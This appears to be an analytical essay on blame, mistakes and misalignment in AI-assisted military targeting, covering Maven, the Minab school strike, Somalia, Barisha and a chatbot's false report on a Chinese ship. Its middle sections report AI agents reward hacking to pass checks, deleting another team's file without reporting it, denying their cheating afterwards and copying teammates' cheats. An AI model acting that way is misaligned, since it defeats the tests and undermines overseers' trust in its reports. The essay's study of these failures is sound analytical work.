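He and colleagues built a model to show how this error affects delegation. A user can decide without studying the case, study it first, or delegate the decision to the system. The system's *bias* is the gap between its choice and the one a well-informed user would make, and the loss from delegating is the square of the bias. But the user perceives a fraction *r* of the bias, where *r* is 1 for a user who judges the system correctly and 0 for one who thinks it has no bias.

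Suppose a commander has to set a safety distance between artillery fire and a village. One unit of bias is 100 metres, and the software sets distances that are too short. The options cost the following:

1. Guessing without studying the ground costs 4, because the right distance typically differs from the usual one by 200 metres.
2. Studying the ground costs 2 in staff time and gives the right distance.
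3. Delegating costs 1 if the software's distances are 100 metres too short, and 9 if they are 300 metres too short.

The commander believes that the bias is 1, expects to lose 1 and delegates. The bias is really 3, so the loss is 9. With a correct belief, the commander would have studied the ground and lost 2. This commander perceives a third of the bias (*r* = 1/3), a larger share than most participants perceived. In their experiment, He and colleagues estimated *r* at between 0.08 and 0.20, depending on the problem. At *r* = 0.20, the commander would have expected to lose only 0.36.

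Surprisingly, the model implies that improving the software can make the user worse off. The table shows the same commander using three versions of the software.

| True bias | Bias the commander perceives | Expected loss from delegating | Choice | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 4 | Studies the ground | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | Delegates | 9 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 | Delegates | 1 |

With the worst version, the commander can see that something is wrong and does the work without the software. Halving the bias makes the software look good enough to trust when it is not, and the loss rises from 2 to 9. A developer could avoid this by publishing how far the software's distances differ from those of experienced officers, so that commanders don't have to guess.

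The loss of 9 required both the commander's mistake and the system's misalignment. If the commander had known the true bias, the loss would have been 2, and if the software had had the bias the commander expected, the loss would have been 1. It is fair to call the commander careless if the army had test results showing the 300-metre error and the commander ignored them. If nobody had run such tests, the commander made the same mistake as most people in the experiment, and whoever put the untested software into service is more to blame.

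Whether the software was misaligned depends on whose intent we consider. If training made it favor short distances against its developer's wishes, it fits DeepMind's definition of misalignment. But the developer may have built it for another army that accepts shorter distances. In that case the software did what its developer intended, and the mistake was buying it without checking. GPT-4o's equal sharing is ambiguous in the same way, since OpenAI may have intended it even if most users would not want it.

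The model also assumes that the user bears the whole loss, which is not true of artillery fire near a village. Suppose the commander knows that the bias is 3 but cares about only a tenth of the harm to the villagers, and army rules forbid guessing. The commander's loss is now 0.9 from delegating and still 2 from studying, so the commander knowingly delegates to biased software. The villagers are in the same danger as before, but the cause is now recklessness, and better information about the software would not have helped. An investigator who looks only at where the shells landed can't distinguish this commander from the one who misjudged the software.

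### When delegation is reasonable

People can still reasonably delegate to systems that don't completely share their values. We hire financial advisers because they know more than we do, even though they charge fees we would rather not pay. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) say that whether it is rational to delegate depends on the accuracy of the agent's beliefs, how well its values match the principal's, and its *reach*, meaning the options open to it.

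One of their examples shows how a difference in interests can outweigh an expert's better information. A box is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, and its owner can open it or leave it shut. She should open it, since that gains her 2 on average. An expert can look inside another box and rule out one of the three values, so an expert with her interests would raise her average gain to 2.33. But this expert's own payoff from opening the box is either 4 higher or 3 lower than hers, with equal probability, so the expert sometimes opens a bad box or leaves a good one shut. Across the 12 equally likely cases, delegating gains her 1.92 on average. The expert's information raises her average gain by 0.33, but the difference in interests lowers it by 0.42, so she should narrowly prefer to decide for herself. If the expert had slightly better information or interests slightly closer to hers, she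 should delegate.

A calculation like this works for one type of decision. Herrmann and colleagues prove that the requirement is far stricter for a principal who is willing to hand over *any* decision. Once she learned what the agent believes and values, she would have to agree with its ranking of every pair of options, which requires near-perfect alignment. Their proof assumes that both parties consistently maximise expected utility, which few people or AI systems do, but they argue that less orderly systems would only make the problem harder.

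This is a strong argument against vague military instructions, although Herrmann and colleagues do not discuss them. Flagging vehicles with a visible launch rail on one road is a narrow task, and an army can count the errors. An order to stop the rocket fire is much closer to letting the system make any decision. The system may have to choose between watching, jamming, striking and waiting, and each choice may expose a difference in values that had no effect on the narrow task. Good results at flagging vehicles are therefore weak grounds for trusting the system with an order to stop the rocket fire.

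Connecting software to more equipment can help or harm. Software connected to surveillance drones as well as artillery might find a way to stop the launches without firing near the village. Software connected to long-range missiles might propose strikes that the staff could not have carried out before, including some very bad ones. Principals can learn which systems to trust by trying them, but Herrmann and colleagues note that this works less well as the stakes rise. An army can tolerate many wrong forecasts of fuel use while it learns, but not many wrong strikes.

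### Agents that meet the test and miss the point

The systems in the die game lied because somebody had asked them to. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, also take improper shortcuts that nobody requested. This is *reward hacking*, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. The hypothetical software that learned to recommend farm sheds was also reward hacking.

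The security company Gray Swan measures how often this happens in ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9 per cent for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did worst, at 62.8 per cent.

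Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a case in which a user gave an agent a vague request to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. It had followed the request as worded, but a person in the same job would probably have known to check with the other team first.

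Gray Swan did not test military systems, so these rates don't estimate the share of targets that an AI would invent. They do show that the same instruction can be fairly safe with one model and unsafe with another. This matters for an army that changes suppliers, as the Pentagon has been doing with its classified work, because orders that were precise enough for the old model may be too vague for the new one.

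It is also unclear how well cheating on small tasks predicts behavior when more is at stake. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that such models are a warning for higher-stakes settings. This is plausible, but the models in the tax game behaved better when the rules were familiar and a charity stood to lose. A model's behavior in one setting is therefore an uncertain guide to its behavior in another, and an army would have to test its own system on its own tasks.

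Asking a system whether it followed the rules is a poor substitute for testing it. The UK's AI Security Institute looked for forbidden actions in its security tests and warned that its monitor may have missed some. It had not prompted any model to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models cheated and that, when asked about it afterwards, they said it was wrong less than half the time.

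Impossible goals may make matters worse. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, writes that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck or cannot take an easier path. If a commander demands 20 launchers by noon in a valley that contains 12, the system has no honest way to meet the target.

Cheating can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 per cent cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. If targeting agents share a log of past recommendations, deleting a bad entry may therefore be safer than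 marking it as rejected.

### Nobody's job in a team of agents

A team can also fail when none of its members cheats. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine (a manager and eight programmers). In one task, they had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set the goals of catching at least 95 per cent of cases and spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

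Those goals were precise but incompatible. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, and the budget would cover treatment for only 14. Catching 27 would have raised the average cost to at least $1,445. The people who set the task had in effect left the agents to decide how many patients to miss. A commander who demands both fast results and no civilian deaths similarly delegates the trade-off between them.

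Teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents running on the same model. The gap was 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 points with two other recent Claude models, and small with two less capable models. But in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all. How a model performs alone therefore doesn't show how a team of copies will behave.

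Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it if they noticed. In the sepsis task, these three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the average gap. The evidence was weaker in the news task. A Claude model labelled the behaviours, so some labels may be wrong.

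It is hard to call any one of these agents misaligned. Each programmer had a part to build and mostly stuck to it, and an agent that rewrote other agents' work without permission could do harm too. The fault was largely in how the work was divided. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably fix the problem. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down what safety required of the whole program and make one agent responsible for meeting those requirements, with the power to change any part.

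Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, on software and consulting tasks rather than military ones. But targeting software can divide work in a similar way, with one agent finding vehicles, another comparing them with a list of protected sites and a third ranking weapons. All three may work correctly without any of them checking how old the list is. An army could make one person responsible for that check, with the authority to hold back any target. In the warehouse case, that person could have kept the building off the target list until someone looked at it again.

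## Where did the fault lie in AI-assisted strikes in Iran, Somalia and Syria?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US databases still listed the site as a military facility, and the Maven Smart System had recommended it as a target for the opening day. The strike resembles the hypothetical warehouse strike but is harder to judge. Officials have since described several people who could have found the error, and United Nations investigators have called the strike a war crime. Maven also played a part in the US campaign in Somalia, where civilian deaths rose after the software was introduced in 2017, and in an attack on a car in Syria in 2019.

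### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building had once been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2017 it seems to have had separate entrances and walls dividing it from the rest of the compound. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. The article summarises a Bloomberg investigation published in September, based on officials who described an unreleased Pentagon review. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps, but US databases still listed the site as military.

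In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the main database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached the people who planned the strike. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report. That report and Bloomberg's account of the note probably draw on the same reporting, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

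The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised long-standing deficiencies. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old. The military therefore had good reason to expect outdated entries among its Iranian targets.

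Planners select fixed sites like this one in advance. Former military leaders interviewed for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) said the site probably came from a list that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, has compiled over decades and that military lawyers examine. Reviewers would normally have looked at the site again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they could have had computer-vision software compare old and new images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this comparison.

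It is also unclear whether commanders used *target vetting*, an optional step that checks the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Making the step optional makes some sense for targets such as missile launchers, which may move while specialists check the evidence, but that reason doesn't apply to buildings.

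Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Work on the target list now took minutes instead of hours. The journalist Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and can process 5,000 with them. She thinks this speed is quietly eroding the military's ability to cross-check. Bloomberg's sources said that hitting more than 1,000 targets on the first day left less time for further confirmation.

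The Pentagon also has teams whose job is to reduce harm to civilians, but none of their members reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Their staff had fallen by about 90 per cent over recent years, to fewer than 20 people across the department, and the team at Central Command had shrunk from ten people to one. The school had a website and an entry on Google Maps, so a ten-minute search would probably have been enough to identify it. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours. Ten people could finish that in two long working days, but one person would need two weeks of twelve-hour days.

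The strike on the Iranian school was the deadliest reported strike of the war, according to 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), but counts of the dead differ. Gizmodo's early report, *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*, gave at least 175. A report by Iran's Foreign Ministry put the number of pupils alone at more than 170. In late March, the UN human rights chief cited a reported total of 168 in OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* (2026). In June, Associated Press' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) gave more than 165.

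The most detailed counts are lower. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, and that independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. The two counts nearly agree and specify who died, so a total of about 157 looks the most reliable. If that total is right, the Foreign Ministry's figure for pupils must be too high.

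### What part did Maven play?

In March, Albergotti's sources blamed people rather than AI. They said analysts had missed small changes in satellite images and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. They thought AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a simple internet search could have prevented it. They also said the military used AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, and much less for fixed sites that people had already identified.

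Six months later, Bloomberg's sources described a larger role for the software. They said some staff at Central Command had relied too much on Maven, and that some users expected it to flag outdated records or contradictions in the intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. The same officials also blamed bad intelligence and old satellite images.

These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People created the false label and left it in the database for years, and it would have been there without Maven. Bloomberg's sources help explain why nobody caught it at the end of the process. Albergotti wrote in March that the early speculation about AI had turned out to be wrong, when the Pentagon's investigation had barely started. The claim that AI would have avoided the error is about software that searches the web or compares images, whereas Maven was working from a record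 that listed the site as military.

Accounts differ on how large a role Maven had in choosing targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon had relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that the language model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. This is hard to reconcile with the modest role that Albergotti's sources described. In the case of the school, though, both accounts could be right. People had put the site in the database long before, and Maven's recommendation helped put it on the list for the first day.

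The timing of the strike greatly affected the number of deaths. Children were in class because the strike came in the opening hour of the war. Schools would probably have closed within a day or two, and the same missiles would then have hit an empty or nearly empty building. A ranking can therefore do harm through timing, even when it adds no false information about a target.

Some staff trusted Maven to perform a check that nobody appears to have built into it, which is slightly different from ordinary automation bias. Their mistake is closer to that of the people in He and colleagues' experiment who assumed that GPT-4o would share their generosity. It is also easier to correct, because an army can tell its staff in one sentence what the software does not check.

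A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for looking after the data or spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said the government keeps primary responsibility for the quality of the data. This is a good defence against the charge that Palantir mislabelled the school, but its strength against the complaint about overreliance depends on what the company had told Maven's users to expect.

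After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The features have reportedly caught some anomalies. Palantir was evidently able to build such a check, which supports the view of Albergotti's sources that software can help with this kind of error. This does not prove that Palantir had a duty to build it earlier.

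However, staff who wrongly expected Maven to find outdated records now have a better reason to expect it, and may stop looking for themselves. Central Command could test this by planting a few outdated entries in a practice list and counting how many its staff find with the new features on and off.

### What the inquiries have found

Officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. But President Trump told reporters in March that, in his opinion, "that was done by Iran". The same month, the New York Times reported preliminary findings that outdated targeting information was to blame. According to Shalev, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded on 19 May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

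The inquiry began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike. CNN later reported that the Pentagon had delayed a related intelligence review (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). In March, more than 120 House Democrats had asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth what part Maven and other AI tools played in identifying the site, but they received no public answer. In June, senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted its investigation. Lawmakers demanded the findings again in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

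In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the investigation until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) and Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) both relayed this. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the report by early December. The public therefore knows about its findings only from officials who chose what to tell journalists, and some of them may want a contractor to share the blame.

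In report A/HRC/63/61, dated 14 September, the UN Human Rights Council's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack when it struck the school. The mission said that the US had a duty to take every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target, and that its failure to do so "went beyond mere negligence". According to the mission, the US acted recklessly, directing the strikes at the school building while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

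An Antiwar.com story, *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), describes the mission as concluding that the US "intentionally targeted a school building". The mission found that US forces had aimed at the building, and rejected the idea that missiles meant for the neighbouring base had hit it by accident. The quoted wording is easy to misread as a finding that US forces wanted to kill children, but someone can deliberately aim at a school after mistaking it for a barracks.

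The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. Trump has said more recently that nobody may ever be able to say what happened. According to Torpey, a senior official told Bloomberg that "The United States does not target civilians", while the Defense Department declined to comment on the UN report. The UN mission had written to Washington three times without a reply. The official's statement does not really answer the mission's accusation that the US knowingly took a risk with civilians' lives. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reported that the mission also accused Tehran of crimes against humanity, so it does not seem to have been looking only for American wrongdoing.

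### Was Minab a mistake or recklessness?

The four questions from earlier (what the operator wanted, what the operator knowingly risked, what the system was pursuing and who could have checked) help to separate the claims. The people who planned and approved the strike appear to have wanted to destroy a Revolutionary Guard facility, and the false label explains why the US aimed at the school. Iran's Foreign Ministry called the school's destruction "deliberate and wanton". If an officer had known that the building was a school and struck it to kill the pupils, that would clearly be misuse. But even the UN mission accused the US of recklessness, not of wanting to kill children.

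Misalignment doesn't describe this case any better because, as far as anyone has reported, Maven ranked military targets using the information it had, and that information was wrong. Under DeepMind's definitions, this is a mistake with an extrinsic reason, like the warehouse strike. The classification could change if the Pentagon's report showed that Maven had recent images of the playground and had learned in training to ignore such evidence, but nobody has reported this.

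A good many people could have checked:

| Who could have checked | What they could have found | Why they did not find it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff maintaining the target database | The analyst's 2019 remarks | The analyst's tool had no link to the database |
| Reviewers in the last two days | New walls, separate entrances and playground markings | They seem to have had old images, and less time than usual |
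| Target-vetting specialists | The same changes and the outdated label | Vetting was optional, and it is unclear whether it took place |
| Central Command's civilian-harm team | The school's website and its entry on Google Maps | The team had one person left, who did not review the site |
| Palantir's engineers, by adding a check to Maven | A clash between the label and newer information | They added such a check only after the strike |

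If any one of the checks in the table had worked, it would probably have prevented the strike, so "structural risk" in DeepMind's strict sense is a poor label for it. Pressure and organisation still help to explain why every check failed. Because there were so many checks in principle, each person could assume that someone else was doing the checking, much as agents in the sepsis experiment did. Some people at Central Command seem to have assumed that Maven was doing it.

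Whether the operators were reckless depends on what risk they knowingly accepted. On the present evidence, an officer who approved the strike on the day seems to have made a mistake rather than acted recklessly. The officer would have seen a long-established military label and a recommendation from Maven, and probably did not know about the 2019 note. This judgement would change if somebody had warned the officer about the age of the images.

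The case for recklessness is stronger against the people who set the conditions. They had reason to know that the database contained old entries, and they ordered an opening assault so large that it shortened the checks. If one in 200 of the first day's 1,000 targets (an invented rate) was really a civilian site with an outdated military label, the list would contain five such sites on average, and the chance that it contained none would be less than 1 per cent (0.995<sup>1000</sup>). Even without knowing about Minab in particular, they could have foreseen that something like it would probably happen.

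Recklessness also requires that the risk be unjustified, and commanders had an argument for speed. Hitting many targets at once may prevent an enemy from firing back, and a base is worth less as a target once its soldiers have left. But this argument applies much more strongly to missile launchers than to a compound that the US had been listing for years. The US and Israel also chose when the war began, so Central Command could have compared the labels of its fixed targets with recent images beforehand, without slowing the attack.

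It is still unclear who knew what. The UN mission attributed awareness of the risk to the United States as a whole. A state can seem more aware than any of its officials if one person knew about the school and another approved the strike. To call a particular commander reckless, investigators would have to show that they knew how old the records were or how few checks remained. The unreleased Pentagon report may contain such evidence, which is one reason its delay matters.

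In March, Human Rights Watch's *Middle East conflict attacks on civilians and harms to children must end* (2026) called on the US to investigate the Minab strike as a war crime, and said that the US appeared not to have taken all feasible precautions. Crootof (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, noted that the US had called its 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan a "tragic incident" and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians there a "tragic mistake", and expected it to describe Minab in much the same way. Such a label could be accurate for the officer who approved the strike but hide a reckless decision by someone more senior. *Mistakes in War*, a 2024 law article, asks whether killing a civilian by mistake can ever be a crime, and whether states as well as individuals should answer for it.

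### Did Maven make strikes in Somalia more dangerous?

One strike is little evidence of whether AI makes targeting safer or more dangerous in general. In November 2026, Airwars and the news site The Intercept tried to answer that question by studying Somalia, where the US had been fighting the Islamist group Al Shabaab for over a decade. *Maven's dawn*, the version of the analysis that Airwars published, reports that Maven reached a base used by US special forces there in December 2017 (Shabibi, 2026). This early version of Maven detected objects in drone video and was far more limited than the platform that ranked targets for the war with Iran.

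*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), The Intercept's version, compares the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. The table uses its figures as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for deaths per strike, which are calculated from the first two rows.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
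|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If the average number of civilians killed per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

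The second part may be partly due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With numbers this small, the gap could easily appear even if the underlying danger of a strike had not changed. A single strike that killed many people could also raise the average noticeably.

A larger problem is that the rules for strikes changed in the same year. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration loosened these requirements and let people lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and more deaths per strike, even without Maven.

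The way people collected the figures may matter too. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, much of the information about strikes before 2019 originally came from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, so who gathered the data changed during the second period. That page estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 from strikes that US forces declared or probably carried out. Its minimum for nearly two decades is lower than the 104 deaths that the Intercept's figures imply for four years, probably because the Intercept included more strikes that local reports attributed to the US on weaker evidence.

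Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. Because the Pentagon rarely says which strikes used AI, he writes, it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. He also says there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reply to people who promise more precise warfare, but the same data cannot show that AI increased harm either. The headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is true but will leave many readers with the impression that AI caused the rise.

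A Palantir spokesperson responded that Maven's technology was critical to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Maven could reduce the civilian deaths in each strike even if the total rose. If software cut civilian deaths per strike by a third but allowed an army to carry out twice as many strikes, total civilian deaths would still rise by a third. One of Maven's aims was to find more targets and strike them sooner, and the rise in strikes is consistent with that aim. A government that wants fewer civilian deaths would have to monitor the number of strikes as well as their accuracy.

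To separate the effect of AI from that of the new rules, researchers would need to compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules and in the same months. The military may not have the records for this. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the military has "no way of knowing" whether specific air strikes used AI.

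The four questions are hard to apply to 153 strikes taken together, because they are about particular people and a particular decision. Some of the strikes with civilian victims may have been mistakes, and in others a commander may have known that civilians were present. But the questions can be applied to the decision to loosen the rules. The administration wanted to kill more Al Shabaab fighters and knowingly gave up a standard of near certainty. That was not necessarily reckless, since near certainty is stricter than the law of war requires. Whether it was justified depends on how much extra danger the administration expected for civilians and what it thought it would gain.

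The decision to try out Maven in Somalia raises a similar doubt. According to Manson's book *Project Maven*, its first-generation models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. They may have been more accurate in Somalia, because developers had first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. But Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts, and Manson writes that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high".

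If the military tried unreliable software in Somalia because errors there would cause it less trouble, it knowingly passed the risk on to Somalis. "Recklessness" would then describe the decision much better than "misalignment", even if the software had often labelled objects wrongly. One would still have to show that commanders acted on the labels without checking them adequately, and no published record connects a label to a particular death in Somalia.

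### The car near Barisha

One strike in Syria does have such a connection. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a 35-year-old farm labourer named Barakat was on his way home from an olive press with two friends when helicopters attacked their vehicle. Both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, were killed. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

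Most US surveillance was pointed at the compound. According to Shabibi, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander then called in the attack. This became public only in 2026, in Manson's book. The US military had rejected Barakat's claim of harm. After an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

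The commander probably wanted to protect the soldiers on the raid from anyone coming to help al-Baghdadi. The system was searching for vehicles and correctly detected one. Nothing in the published account suggests that it classified the men as fighters, so misalignment is a poor description. The case also differs from Minab, where Maven recommended a target based on a false record. Near Barisha, the apparent error came when people decided what the vehicle was doing there.

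Whether anyone could have checked the vehicle depends on how much time the commander had. Another aircraft might have followed it for a few minutes and seen whether it was heading for the compound or just driving through the village. With troops in danger and most cameras trained on the raid, this may not have been possible. "Mistake" fits if the commander had some reason to think the vehicle was a threat, but the decision was reckless if the commander was willing to attack any vehicle nearby. The results of the second review might show which is closer to the truth.

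Maven still made a difference, because without the detection the car might have driven on. Suppose that 90 civilian vehicles pass near a series of raids, and that commanders wrongly judge one in ten of the detected vehicles to be hostile. If human observers detect 40 per cent of the vehicles, commanders will order about four attacks on civilians. If software detects 90 per cent, they will order about eight, even though their judgment is no worse and every detection is correct. An army that tests only how well the software finds vehicles would record this change as an improvement.

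## How can AI output shape a command decision without the commander knowing?

Near Barisha, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the apparent error came from people who judged it hostile. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the false judgment came from a chatbot, and the officers who acted on it apparently thought an analyst had made it. US forces were about to board a Chinese ship when they found out. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN that September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

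### The report about the Chinese ship

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) retells CNN's account in detail. The events ran as follows:

1. US Special Operations Command Pacific, based in Hawaii, had intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo.
2. An analyst at Special Operations Command put this intelligence to a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and similar data) and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme.
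3. The analyst used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, then circulated it.
4. The military planned to intercept the ship. Armed personnel prepared to board it, and aircraft took off.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered the chatbot's error and called the operation off.

CNN's evidence is reasonably good, given that the operation was secret. In the CNN paragraphs quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), four people described the plan to intercept the ship. Two of them described the boarding party, and one of those two, along with a third person, described the aircraft. The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from a single source and is a judgment about how China would have reacted to a boarding, which might have led to shooting or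 only to an angry protest.

CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to its questions. It is also unclear how the analyst worded the question, how confidently the chatbot answered, and what made officials look again. The reason for the second look matters because it would show whether the military's procedures worked, though very late, or whether the military was lucky that one officer happened to be suspicious.

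### How a guess becomes a finding

Intelligence usually passes through several people before it reaches a commander, and each tends to shorten it. This table uses invented wording to show how a chatbot's guess could end up being reported as fact.

| Who passes on the claim | Wording | What the next reader can no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | "Item 14 may be a part for enriching uranium" | The part's many harmless uses |
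| Analyst | "The manifest probably includes enrichment parts" | That a chatbot interpreted the manifest |
| Staff officer | "Intelligence reports enrichment parts on board" | That the claim was only probable |
| Briefer | "A Chinese ship is carrying nuclear components" | That everything rests on one line of a manifest |

No one in this chain has to lie or be especially careless. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that the familiar format of the analyst's report apparently made a flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Suppose standard cargo reports are right 95 per cent of the time and a chatbot's reading of a manifest is right 60 per cent of the time. A commander might reasonably board a ship at a 5 per cent risk of error but refuse at 40 per cent. A commander who sees only the format will assume the lower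 risk.

Readers also rely on one another. If four people in a row each check a report properly and catch half the errors, about 6 per cent of errors get past all of them (0.5<sup>4</sup>). If each assumes that the others have checked, and so catches only one error in 20, about 81 per cent get through (0.95<sup>4</sup>). The report carries the same four names in both cases, so the names don't show how well it was checked. It is hard to fault any one reader for trusting the one before, because an intelligence service would produce hardly any reports if everyone rechecked everything.

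Something similar happened in news coverage of the ship. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with discovering that the report was AI-generated. In CNN's original account, officials discovered this, and the analyst had put the report together. The retelling therefore credited the person who made the mistake with catching it. Someone who read the story in five outlets might also think that five newsrooms had confirmed it, when all five were relying on CNN. Commanders can likewise mistake two intelligence reports for independent confirmation if both trace back to one chatbot answer.

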